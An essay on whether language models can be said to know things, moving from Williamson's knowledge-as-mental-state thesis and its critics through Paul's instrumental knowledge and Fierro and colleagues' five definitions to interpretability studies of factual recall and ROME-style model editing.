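A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, even though his risk of getting caught grows the longer he stays. Williamson's explanation is that the burglar knew when he entered that there was a diamond in the house. Logins quotes and defends this explanation in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*.

Saying only that he had a true belief that there was a diamond in the house would be a worse explanation. Somebody might have told him that the diamond was under the bed when it was in a drawer. His belief would still have been true, but he would have looked under the bed, found nothing and probably gone home. If he knew there was a diamond in the house, his belief did not rest on a mistake like this, so it was more likely to last through the night.

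To put this in terms of probabilities, suppose that 150 burglars (an invented figure) each enter a house believing there is a diamond inside.

| On entering, the burglar | Burglars | Search all night |
|---|---|---|
| knows that there is a diamond | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| believes it truly without knowing it | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| believes it falsely | 50 | 10 (20%) |

Of the 100 burglars with a true belief, 70 search all night. So if we learn only that a burglar's belief is true, we should put the chance that he searches all night at 70%, and if we learn that he knows, we should put it at 90%. Knowing also makes a bigger difference to the rate than having a true belief does. Of the 90 burglars who don't know, 26 search all night, or 29%, which is 61 percentage points below the rate for those who know. The gap between burglars with a true belief and those without one is 50 points, from 70% to 20%.

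This depends on how many burglars are in the middle row. If only two believed truly without knowing, true belief would predict almost as well as knowledge. It also depends on those burglars giving up much more often than the ones who know, which we could check only by observation.

### An agent looking for a file

The same thing could happen with a software agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a folder, and receives the result as text. Suppose two agents have to find a signed lease on a company's shared drive. One has read an accurate index that lists the lease but not its folder. The other has read a message that mistakenly places the lease in the Archive folder, when it is in the Legal folder. If agents have beliefs, both start with a true belief that the lease is somewhere on the drive. The agent with the message opens Archive, finds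 nothing and reports that the lease is missing. The agent with the index keeps searching until it reaches Legal. A developer estimating how long each agent would run might sensibly ask which of them knows that the lease is on the drive.

But these agents also differ internally, because they have processed different text. The developer could make much the same estimate by reading that text, without checking whether it is true. The burglars in Williamson's example also differ internally, because they have different reasons for thinking there is a diamond. To find out what knowing adds, we have to compare cases in which the reasons are the same.

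Suppose another agent reads an identical index that somebody forged, and the lease is on the drive only by coincidence. This agent doesn't know that the lease is there. With the same weights and random seed, it will open the same folders in the same order as the first agent unless it finds something that exposes the forgery. Whether it does depends on what else is on the drive, which can't be determined from its internal state at the start. Williamson is therefore right that predicting a long search may require facts about the searcher's surroundings. But the relevant fact may only need to be that nothing on the drive will discredit the index, rather than that the searcher *knows*.

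### Would well-supported belief do as well?

P. D. Magnus and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the burglar keeps searching because of a belief that will survive scrutiny. Logins replies that surviving scrutiny could mean two things. It might mean that the belief is stubborn, but plenty of people who know things aren't stubborn about them, so stubbornness can't explain their persistence. Or it might mean that the belief will hold up against the truth whatever an inquiry finds, and he suspects that such a belief is simply knowledge.

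Logins doesn't say enough about a belief that the person's own evidence supports well. Such a belief can be false, so it isn't knowledge, and the person may be quite willing to give it up. It also seems to explain a case from Bernard Molyneux, in which somebody removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows that there is a diamond in the house, but he will spend all night looking for it. Logins concedes that knowledge can't explain this search. He claims only that it explains many others, and he challenges his opponents to identify the internal state that is supposed to explain them all. That is a fair demand to make about people, but it is easier to meet for a software agent, because a developer can inspect its weights and input.

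Logins also gives a reason why knowledge should last longer. He imagines a series of burglars who know that there is a diamond, and a matching series whose beliefs are true but don't count as knowledge, perhaps because they could too easily have been false. Each burglar then finds some evidence that there is no diamond, such as an empty safe. Logins thinks it natural that more of the burglars who know will carry on. But if two matching burglars have the same reasons for their belief and find the same empty safe, it is hard to see why they should react differently. The claim is plausible if people who know usually have better reasons, but then those reasons, rather than the knowledge, would seem to explain why they carry on.

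Jens Kipper offers another rival explanation, that the burglar keeps searching because he still believes the diamond is there. This continuing belief predicts the search better than what he knew on arrival. Logins answers that two things can go together without one causing the other, as when somebody digests lunch while walking around an office. He adds that Williamson asked which features of the burglar's *arrival* led to the long search. The comparison with digestion seems unfair, because believing at midnight that the diamond is still there is a good reason to open one more drawer. But the two explanations are compatible, since knowing at the start may help to explain why the belief lasted, and the belief may explain each further hour of searching.

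Logins thinks that knowledge would still explain some emotions even if it explained no actions. In another of Williamson's examples, a visitor knocks and you don't answer. If he knows that you are in, he will probably take offence, but if he merely believes it, he is more likely to conclude that you are out. Logins adds that some emotions seem to require a fact. Robert Gordon pointed out that it sounds wrong to say that a neighbour is glad that Martian spaceships are circling the Earth, even if the neighbour is convinced that they are. Still, a visitor who is sure that you are in, and wrong, may feel just as offended. We can't then say that he is offended *that you are ignoring him*, but this may only limit how we describe the feeling, not what caused it.

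Logins also cites experiments by John Turri, in which people's predictions of someone's behaviour followed their judgments about what that person knew more closely than their judgments about what the person believed. People also made predictions faster when they based them on judgments about knowledge. This is evidence about how people predict behaviour, and a concept can be useful for prediction without corresponding to a separate cause. *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* argues that certain findings about how the brain attributes knowledge do support a conclusion about knowledge itself. That conclusion is only that some mental state is sufficient for knowing, and Williamson needs one that is also necessary.

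### What the view costs

In *Is knowing a state of mind?*, Fricker (2009) objects to the step from contents to attitudes. Someone can accept that what people believe depends partly on their surroundings and still deny that the difference between knowing and merely believing is a difference in their minds. Williamson admits that this position is consistent but says it has "no natural motivation", because the usual reason for treating attitudes as internal is a general internalism that would also rule out the Twin Earth conclusion about contents.

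Smith offers a motivation for internalism that Twin Earth cases do not defeat. It seems that nobody should be able to change another person's state of mind without affecting that person's body or senses. Several kinds of externalism allow such changes, which Smith calls switching, so he compares these views by how fast the switching would be, how close its cause would have to be, and how often it would happen.

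| What the mental state depends on | Speed | Cause | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural substances, as on Twin Earth | Slow | Nearby | Rare |
| How other speakers use a word | Slow | Nearby | Common |
| The object a person is pointing out | Fast | Nearby | Rare |
| Whether a person really sees something | Fast | Nearby | Rare |
| Whether a person knows something | Fast | Distant | Common |

Someone who looks at an apple and says "That apple is overripe" gets a new belief as soon as a trickster swaps it for one that looks the same. A belief can change in this way only if the change is to something that is currently affecting the person, though an apple on a video call may count. Knowledge has no such limit. If an astronaut stranded billions of miles away shaves his head, his friends on Earth stop knowing that he has a full head of hair, hours before light from the spacecraft could reach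 them. People also lose knowledge this way all the time in ordinary life. For example, Smith stops knowing that his bin is on the kerb when a neighbour wheels it in.

No signal travels faster than light in the astronaut's case. A woman whose husband dies abroad becomes a widow at once, before she hears about it, and this breaks no law of physics. But nobody thinks widowhood is a state of mind, and the comparison suggests that knowing may not be one either. Smith presents this as a drawback of the view, not a refutation.

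Logins replies that we would have to accept the same consequence for regret. A man who regrets that a shopfront is still blue strictly stops regretting it when somebody far away paints it red, and regret is surely a mental state. But elsewhere in the same article, Logins has to explain why gladness and regret are not kinds of knowing, and one of his suggestions is that sentences about such emotions only *presuppose* the fact and don't entail it. If so, the man may go on regretting after the shopfront is painted, and the comparison with knowing fails. Seeing and remembering are closer to knowing, but Stich had already classed both as hybrids.

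### Mental but not internal

If Williamson is right, "The model knows who the mayor of Larkford is" could describe a mental state of the model, provided that the model has mental states, which his thesis doesn't establish. On his view, a subject also has to grasp a proposition to know it, so a model that couldn't grasp the proposition that Ana Ruiz is mayor couldn't know it, however reliably it produced her name.

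Suppose the model meets this condition and, on Monday, knows that Ruiz is mayor. By Wednesday Ben Cole is in office, so the model no longer knows who the mayor is, even though its run is identical to Monday's. Stich would say that its psychology hasn't changed. Williamson would have to say that it is in a different mental state. They could still agree on every number in both runs and on which answer is true.

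On Williamson's view, a state can therefore be mental without being internal. Knowing who the mayor is isn't internal on either his view or Stich's. Even if Williamson is right, researchers couldn't read a model's knowledge off its activations. At most, they could find something there that usually accompanies knowing. But this limit doesn't rule out that a model's knowing is a state of mind.

Whether the model knows also depends on more than who is mayor of Larkford now. Suppose Cole resigns on Friday and Ruiz returns to office. The same prompt and seed give the same activations as on Monday, and "Ana Ruiz" is again the right answer. But the model is right only by luck, like the woman whose ball somebody put back in the basket while she was out, so it still doesn't know. On Williamson's view, Monday's run and Friday's run involve different mental states, although the model is the same inside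 and Ruiz is mayor on both days.

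## The view that reliable correct answers amount to knowledge

Most people who test language models say that a model knows the answers if it keeps answering correctly, without asking whether knowing is a state of mind. Some philosophers think this is more than a convenient way of talking. They hold that a model does know about something if it reliably gives correct answers about it, at least in one useful sense of the word.

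### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) said that such a model has "instrumental knowledge". Roughly, a model has it if it can produce suitable text for a certain kind of task, such as summarizing an article or adding numbers. They contrasted it with people's "worldly" knowledge. They thought a model might be able to build some worldly knowledge out of the instrumental kind, but admitted that this idea takes "a leap of faith".

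L. A. Paul, the philosopher of the pair, gave a fuller account in 2026. It keeps truth, belief and justification as the three parts of knowledge, as in the traditional definition, but weakens the requirements for belief and justification. For Paul, knowing something means possessing information and using it to guide action. A model therefore needs only instrumental beliefs, which are roughly pieces of information that it has and uses, rather than beliefs like a person's. It also doesn't need to have reasons, because its reliability serves as the justification.

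Her example is Koraku-en, a garden in the Japanese city of Okayama. A model that reliably answers "Okayama" when asked where the garden is has instrumental knowledge of its location, but a model that just as reliably answers "Kyoto" does not. Instrumental knowledge is therefore factive, and it depends on the world as much as knowing does for Stich or Williamson. When Ben Cole takes office in Larkford, the model loses its instrumental knowledge of who the mayor is, though nothing inside it has changed.

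Paul's reservation about her own account is that a model's reliability varies with context. Her garden gives a rough illustration. LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models that look nothing up, has two entries on it under different spellings. Both place the garden in Okayama, but *Koraku-en* dates it to 1700 and *Korakuen Garden* dates it to 1687. Either year is defensible, because work on the garden began in 1687 and finished in 1700. The coordinates are harder to reconcile, because they are about 1.25 kilometres apart and a square garden of the size given in the second entry would be only 365 metres across. Someone could rely on these entries for which city the garden is in, but not for where in the city it is.

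LLMpedia says both entries were generated from "purely parametric knowledge", meaning from a model's weights alone, and warns in the same notice that they may contain inaccuracies. An inaccurate claim can't be knowledge in Paul's sense, or in any other sense that requires what is known to be true.

It is also hard to decide which answers to count when measuring reliability. When asked who the mayor of Larkford is, the model names whoever held the post in its training data. Answers from old data are rarely wrong about capital cities, but they are wrong about mayors more often as the years pass. Whether Monday's answer was reliable depends on whether we group it with answers about places, office-holders, or small-town mayors a year after training ended. Epistemologists face the same difficulty, which they call the generality problem, when they explain human knowledge in terms of reliability.

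### Five definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and turned each into a condition on a model. They began with belief, which they defined as giving a proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives, for instance if "Okayama" is much more probable than "Kyoto" after the words "Koraku-en is in". The comparison is needed because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

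They also defined a stricter kind of belief, which I will call consistent belief. M consistently believes p if it believes p and everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false.

| Name | M knows p if and only if |
|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | p is true, and M consistently believes p |
| j-knowledge (justification) | p is true, M believes p, and M or its inference to p is partly interpretable, which counts as justification |
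| g-knowledge (*sui generis*, "of its own kind") | M's "knowledge bank" includes p |
| v-knowledge (virtue) | p is true, M believes p, and what causes M to believe p is motivated only by truthfulness |
| p-knowledge (predictive accuracy) | M probably has tb-knowledge of p, and probably has tb-knowledge of each relevant proposition that it would believe if it believed p |

Taken literally, tb-knowledge is impossible for people too. Somebody who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has thought of yet. In practice, Fierro and colleagues would test a sample of what follows from p. Their last definition considers only relevant consequences and lets the model miss a few, and they suggest 95% as a possible threshold.

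The virtue definition is meant to exclude lucky success. In an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, a careful and fair judge convicts an innocent man because the evidence was fabricated. Someone then secretly swaps the man for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person, but not because of the judge's care and fairness.

Fierro and colleagues associate g-knowledge with Williamson, but the fit is poor because the formula doesn't include truth as a condition. On a reading they call extreme, the model is its own knowledge bank and knows whatever it outputs.

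### One model under all five

Suppose a tester asks a model which city Koraku-en is in, wording the question ten ways. The model answers "Okayama" nine times and "Kanazawa" once. It also answers yes when asked whether Koraku-en is a short walk from Kanazawa Castle, which is more than 300 kilometres from Okayama. Does the model know that the garden is in Okayama?

The model doesn't have tb-knowledge, because it believes something that implies the garden is elsewhere. It would lack tb-knowledge even if all ten of its answers had been correct.

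The model may have j-knowledge. This definition requires only ordinary belief, and the model clearly favours "Okayama", but the belief must also be justified. Fierro and colleagues would accept a training text that states the fact and is the source of the model's answer, or correct reasoning that leads to it. If the tester finds either, the model knows where the garden is by this definition, despite its mistake about the castle.

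On the extreme reading of g-knowledge, the model knows both that the garden is in Okayama and that it is in Kanazawa, because it has output both statements. On a more demanding reading, the model would need a separate component that holds what it knows. In 2024, Fierro and colleagues were not aware of anyone who had identified one.

The answers alone can't show whether the model has v-knowledge, because that depends on why it gave them. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to the training data, then using a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, to check whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable data. But they consider testing for intellectual virtue in a model to be an open problem in general.

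Whether the model has p-knowledge depends on which questions the tester considers relevant. On only the ten wordings and the question about the castle, the model gets 9 out of 11 right, or 82%, which is below the 95% threshold. If the tester adds 39 easy questions, such as whether a visitor to Okayama could see the garden, and the model gets them all right, its score rises to 48 out of 50, or 96%, and the same model now counts as having p-knowledge.

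Fierro and colleagues ran a small test of this kind to see whether Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers conflict, the researchers concluded that the model lacked tb-knowledge. But they credited it with j-knowledge, because it could explain correctly, step by step, why platypuses are mammals, and with p-knowledge, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases.

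The conflict may be less serious than it looks. People say that dogs have four legs without denying that some dogs have three, so a tester who treats every short answer as an exact belief can find contradictions in almost anyone. The model's answer about mammals may have been the same kind of generalization, since its longer explanation correctly stated that "most other mammals" give birth to live young.

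### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed researchers, whom they recruited through philosophy and computer science mailing lists and their own university contacts. Of the 105 respondents, 50.4% considered themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. Respondents were asked to imagine that a scientist had used forensic and DNA analysis to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated informal versions of the five definitions, applied to this case, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). They also answered questions about whether language models have, or could have, knowledge.

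In the table, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagree" a rating of 1 or 2.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| j-knowledge | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| g-knowledge | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| v-knowledge | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| p-knowledge | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |
| Do models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
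| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The survey groups were small and self-selected. About 53 philosophers responded, so the 11% who said that models have knowledge now were about six people. The informal definitions also differed from the formal ones. The informal definition of tb-knowledge left out the consistency requirement, so the philosophers who rejected that definition may have been rejecting plain true belief. The informal definition of p-knowledge included the word "useful", which Fierro and colleagues think may have misled people into believing that all knowledge has to serve some goal.

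Only 22% of the philosophers surveyed and 7% of the computer scientists said that non-human entities cannot know things. The question was deliberately worded to allow for animals. Respondents were more divided on whether knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans. Among the philosophers, 33% thought it should and 30% thought the definition should be the same. Among the computer scientists, 44% wanted a different definition and 34% wanted the same one.

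Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about models because they favour slightly different definitions of knowledge. This may be partly right, since the groups clearly differ on whether true belief counts as knowledge. But both leaned towards the justification and virtue definitions, so they may also disagree about what models do. The published percentages don't show whether the people who accepted true belief as knowledge were the ones who thought models have knowledge.

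Most philosophers rejected p-knowledge, but Fierro and colleagues think it matches current research practice better than the other four definitions. It also seems the closest of the five to Paul's account, because both judge knowledge by how well it works.

### From a score to a claim about knowledge

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Suppose a model scores 78% on a chemistry benchmark. To conclude that it knows a lot of chemistry, we first have to assume that it would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. This statistical assumption requires the questions to be a fair sample that the model hasn't already seen. We then have to assume that being able to answer such questions amounts to knowledge. No benchmark score can support this second assumption, though Paul's account does.

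The fill-in-the-blank test in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, a 2019 paper by Fabio Petroni and colleagues, is an early example of this reasoning. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model can pass the test by answering correctly under just one wording of the question. The model that placed Koraku-en in both Okayama and Kanazawa would therefore pass.

Calderon and colleagues' 2026 test is much stricter because it requires mostly correct answers to several questions. Some ask for the fact in reverse, so one about the garden might be "Which famous garden is in Okayama?" But the garden model could still pass, because the test doesn't check for conflicting beliefs elsewhere.

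An average score also doesn't show how reliably a model answers questions about each fact, which matters for most of the definitions. A model that scores 90% may get nine facts in ten right however the question is worded, and the rest wrong. Or it may get every fact right for nine wordings in ten. The first model knows most of the facts by almost any standard based on performance, while the second knows all or none of them, depending on how much reliability the standard requires.

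In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that leading models match or exceed human performance on benchmarks of graduate-level scientific knowledge and other subjects. But they treat scores as only provisional evidence of underlying ability. The training data may have included the questions, or the model may rely on superficial patterns that correlate with the right answers. If so, its performance can collapse when the questions are changed slightly. Errors can also be misleading, because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

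### Does it matter what produces the answers?

The main objection to equating reliable answers with knowledge is that doing so ignores how a model produces those answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up whatever the user types in a giant table of possible exchanges and giving the listed reply. Its answers about Koraku-en could be perfect, but few people would say that it knows anything about the garden. Millière and Buckner note that language models aren't literally like this, because they can memorize only a limited amount and they produce text that wasn't in their training data. Block's example still shows that a system might answer well without knowing what it is answering about.

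Functionalists reply that nothing more is needed. They define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it does, rather than by what it is made of. If information about the garden enters a model through training and then guides its answers, travel plans and directions, it plays the role of knowledge. We don't inspect people's brains before saying they know where Okayama is. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue similarly from everyday practice. As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, because we are justified in saying that models answer questions, we are also justified in attributing to them the beliefs and intentions that answering involves.

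This reply is convincing against anyone who thinks that only a brain can know things. It is weaker as a defence of test scores, because a functionalist also cares about how a system's states affect one another. In Block's machine, the entry that places the garden in Okayama doesn't affect the entry about which train to take, so no single piece of information guides both answers. A functionalist can therefore deny that the machine knows where the garden is. Counting correct answers isn't enough to tell whether a model is different. We could change the information in one place and see whether the related answers change too, or look at what happens inside the model. Paul's requirement that a knower *use* information seems to call for the same kind of evidence.

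Goddu, Noë and Thompson raise a different objection in *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and Paul. They compare a language model to a map, which doesn't know the way home, or an abacus, which isn't clever at arithmetic. People use such tools for their own purposes, and the knowledge belongs to the tools' makers and users. In their view, a model performs our tasks and has none of its own, so it isn't an agent and can't know anything.

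The comparison with a map is a good objection to the idea that containing information is enough for knowledge, but Paul also requires that the information guide action. A map doesn't act on its information, while a software agent searching for a lease chooses which folder to open based on what it has read. Goddu and colleagues would answer that the agent isn't really acting, because the search serves somebody else's purpose. That can't be the whole reason, since a hired bookkeeper also works for somebody else's purposes and certainly knows things. They would have to add that the bookkeeper has aims of his own, which would make the dispute about whether knowing requires having aims.

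They also argue that predicting what comes next isn't the same as understanding what causes it. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light repeating on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that it comes from a traffic light outside. This is a good reason to doubt that prediction alone gives a model an understanding of causes, but not to deny that a model knows simpler facts. For example, plenty of people know when high tide is without knowing why there are tides.

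### Do models have world models?

Paul thinks language models seem to lack world models, which is one reason for calling their knowledge merely instrumental. A world model is something inside a system that represents how part of the world is arranged or works. Researchers disagree about whether language models have them, and partly about what would count as one. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* sets a fairly high standard, requiring a world model to be compressed, to capture causes and to be something the system can run as a simulation. Millière and Buckner also consider a lower standard, based on Yildirim and Paul's work, which requires only that the system's internal states mirror the structure of its surroundings and that its success depends on this mirroring.

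Much of the evidence on both sides comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations to flip a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. By the lower standard, Othello-GPT has a world model. But later studies suggested that it relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than a single consistent method for tracking the board. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves to find the best one, as the higher standard requires. It is unclear whether any of these findings apply to models trained on ordinary text.

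Robertson and Wolff, in *LLMs have "mental" models*, adapted methods that psychologists use with people to test language models on physical systems. They asked how much a system of pulleys multiplies force, and included parts that did not affect the answer. They conclude that language models do build internal models of such systems. But they infer this from the answers, so their conclusion is open to the same doubt as any benchmark score, though a well-designed experiment can rule out more shortcuts.

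On the other side, Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues from chess and other examples that language models can't build adequate models of the world and keep them up to date. He wrote in 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. A researcher quoted in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* argues that good predictions on a familiar task don't show that a system has found ideas that also work for new kinds of problems, as Newton's did. This argument depends less than Marcus's on any particular model.

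Paul's claim that language models have instrumental knowledge doesn't depend on whether they have world models, because a model can be reliable about which city a garden is in without one. If they do have world models, contrary to her view, they may have some worldly knowledge as well.

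## Knowledge and recall as names for an internal process

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often call the associations in a model's weights "knowledge", and the computation that turns an association into an answer "recall", even when the answer is false. They treat knowledge as an internal state and don't require it to be true. A mistake learned in training can therefore count as knowledge, which it couldn't if knowledge meant reliably answering correctly. If this position is right, a sentence about what a model knows describes only the model.

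### Weakening the link with truth

Even philosophers who deny that knowledge must be true rarely go this far. In *Knowing Falsely*, Bricker (2021) argues that people can know strictly false things, but only if they are very close to the truth.

Bricker's main evidence comes from vision. In a 2001 experiment, Sheth and Shimojo briefly showed people a target on a screen and asked them to point to where it had been with a computer mouse. People consistently pointed too close to the centre of their gaze, typically by a few degrees or less. Later studies found the same bias, which seems to come from the way the eye and brain process what we see. If our beliefs about where things are share this error, most of them are slightly false. If knowledge required strict truth, we would then hardly ever know where anything is, so Bricker would rather relax that requirement.

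Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri had argued for a similar conclusion from everyday approximations. A woman says it is 75°F outside when it is 75.1°F, and we still say she knows the temperature. Bricker doubts her belief is false, because she probably believes only that it is *about* 75°F. He thinks the visual cases avoid this objection, since experiments measure the error directly. But a person who points to a spot may also believe only that the target was roughly there.

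For language models, accepting near-truth as enough for knowledge would help mainly with numbers. A model that gives a town's population as 41,000 when the true figure is 41,250 might count as knowing the population. But a model that names Ana Ruiz as mayor of Larkford after Ben Cole has replaced her has not given a nearly true answer.

In the later article that raised the problem of switching, Bricker asks whether knowing would be easier to accept as a mental state if it didn't require strict truth. Bricker considers three weaker requirements and endorses none. The first, near-truth, changes little, because people who hadn't heard of Lincoln's death would still stop knowing that he was president the moment he died.

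Buckwalter and Turri's version requires only that a belief be accurate enough for the person's purposes. Bricker imagines an office worker who knows the code for the front door. Somebody changes the code while she is out, so her belief immediately becomes useless for getting in, and she loses her knowledge without any contact with the keypad.

In the most radical version, some sociologists count as knowledge whatever a community accepts as knowledge. On this view, the people of a remote settlement can go on knowing that Lincoln is president for a week after his death. When everyone except one woman, who is ill in bed, hears the news at a town meeting, she stops knowing it too, because her neighbours no longer accept it.

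In all three versions, a distant event can end a person's knowledge without changing anything inside her. Bricker concludes that the connection between knowledge and the outside world "runs far deeper than the factivity constraint". Removing the truth requirement from the definition of knowledge is therefore not enough to make it an internal state, because whether a person knows something may still depend on her purposes or her community's opinions. A researcher who wants a purely internal state has to define it by what happens inside.

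### What researchers call knowledge

Many interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, use "knowledge" roughly as a name for an internal process, without saying so. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) represent a fact as a "knowledge tuple" of a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, location and Seattle. They use the same term when the object is wrongly given as Paris, and they call their collection of invented claims "false facts".

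Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sort model answers into three "categories of knowledge", two of which contain only false answers. One of these two contains answers that depend little on anything the model learned about the subject, so "knowledge" there seems to mean no more than "answer". Elsewhere they use the word more carefully, for associations in the weights.

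These uses would sound absurd to most epistemologists, but they may be harmless if the words refer to a definite process. The best-known account of that process comes from experiments on models' correct answers.

### How a model gets from Beats Music to Apple

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the attribute that completes the sentence is "Apple". They describe three steps:

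1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, MLPs add many associations to the hidden state at "Music". This is the last token of the name, and the first position where attention can combine the whole name.
2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention carries information about the relation to the last position in the prompt, at "by".
3. **Extraction.** In later layers, attention at the last position draws on the enriched state at "Music" and adds a signal for "Apple".

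Cheang and colleagues summarize the steps a little differently. In their version, middle-layer attention carries information about the subject to the last position, and the upper layers then extract the attribute. Geva and colleagues found that attention often does the carrying and the extracting in a single operation. The formula for what attention adds to the last position shows how this is possible:

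$$\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{N} A_{Nc}^{\ell,j}\,\mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1}\,W_{VO}^{\ell,j}$$

- $\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell}$ is the list of numbers that attention in layer $\ell$ adds at position $N$, the last one.
- $H$ is the number of attention heads, which are parts of the layer that work side by side, and $j$ picks out one head.
- $c$ picks out a position in the prompt, from the first to the last.
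- $A_{Nc}^{\ell,j}$ is the attention weight, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much head $j$ takes from position $c$. For each head, these weights add up to 1.
- $\mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state at position $c$ after the previous layer.
- $W_{VO}^{\ell,j}$ is a matrix of trained weights that transforms whatever head $j$ takes.

The contribution of the subject is the part of this sum for the positions of "Beats" and "Music". The attention weight determines how much of the subject's state reaches the last position, and the matrix can turn that state into a signal for "Apple" on the way. (The formula leaves out some rescaling that models also perform.)

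Researchers can test whether the subject's contribution matters by blocking it. Suppose one head gives the five words of the prompt weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Blocking the subject sets the first two weights to zero, and the program rescales the others to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 so that they add up to 1 again. The researchers then continue the run and measure how much less probable "Apple" has become.

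Geva and colleagues did this in two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, because information might otherwise get through just before or after the blocked layer. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers made the correct answer up to 60% less probable. Blocking the other words in earlier layers reduced its probability by 35% to 45%. They therefore think the relation reaches the last position before the information about the subject does.

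They also examined what the enriched state contains by converting it into probabilities for words, which the program normally does only with the last hidden state. For the football player Joe Montana, the highest-scoring words in GPT-J included "NFL" and "quarterback". Across subjects, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When the researchers switched off the early MLPs in GPT-2, this share fell by about 88%.

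But not all of these words are true of the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2 gave "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The early layers gather associations of very mixed quality, so we can't tell from enrichment alone which of them are facts.

Attention extracts the correct attribute selectively from the subject's enriched state. The attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in that state, but first in what attention added to the last position. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer ranked the eventual answer first in this way for 68% of the prompts.

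### Putting a state back

Researchers can block a connection to show that a model needs it. They can also test what a particular hidden state contributes by patching, which means copying the state from one run into another and checking how the answer changes. Meng and colleagues used a version of patching called causal tracing. They first ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name, so that the model lost much of the information about which building it was. They then repeated the noisy run with one hidden state restored to its original value.

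Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring what an MLP had added recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for what attention had added. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts about a subject mainly through MLPs in its middle layers.

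Geva and colleagues emphasize earlier MLPs, and they also found that some attention heads have associations between subjects and attributes in their weights. A model may therefore not keep the fact that Apple owns Beats Music in any one place.

Both methods measure the probability of an answer the researcher has chosen, and they would work just as well for a false answer. Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so the name "factual recall" partly reflects how they chose their sample. Cheang and colleagues later extended the method to wrong answers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They found that when a false answer has a strong learned link to the subject, such as Chicago for Barack Obama's birthplace, the models produce it through largely the same internal process as a correct one.

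In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to familiar names. A feature here is a pattern of activation that goes with a recognizable kind of input. By default, the model tends to respond that it can't answer, and the familiar-name features suppress this tendency. When the researchers switched on such features for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. A familiar name can therefore start the model answering even if it can't produce anything accurate about that person.

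### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

If the process does not depend on whether an association is true, researchers should be able to give it a false one. Meng and colleagues tried this in 2022 with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of one MLP so that a model will, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris.

ROME treats the second half of the MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. The key, $k_*$, is the list of numbers that the first half of the MLP computes at the end of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues average it over several texts that end with the name. The value, $v_*$, is what the MLP should produce in response. They find it by adjusting an artificial output, step by step, until the model gives the new answer. A second condition keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were before. The edit then replaces the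 original weight matrix $W$ with a new one:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

$C$ records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. Applying the new matrix to $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the denominator cancels. The formula disturbs the other associations in the layer as little as possible.

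The edit may still affect other subjects whose keys are similar to the edited subject's. Suppose keys had only two numbers, the Space Needle's key was (1, 0), another Seattle building's was (0.6, 0.8), and we could ignore $C$. The edit would then move the other building's output 60% as far as it moved the Space Needle's, which might be enough to make the model place that building in Paris too.

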